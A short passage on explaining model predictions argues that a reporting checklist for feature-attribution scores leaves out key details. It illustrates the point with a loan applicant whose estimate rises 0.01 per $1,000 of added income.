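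The checklist omits the change the reader cares about, whether the scores are slopes or contributions, and the range of distances over which a sign holds. A report on the loan applicant could add that the scores are contributions relative to past applicants, not slopes. It could also state that raising her income by $1,000, $5,000, $10,000 or $20,000, with her other features unchanged, raises the estimate by 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, respectively.
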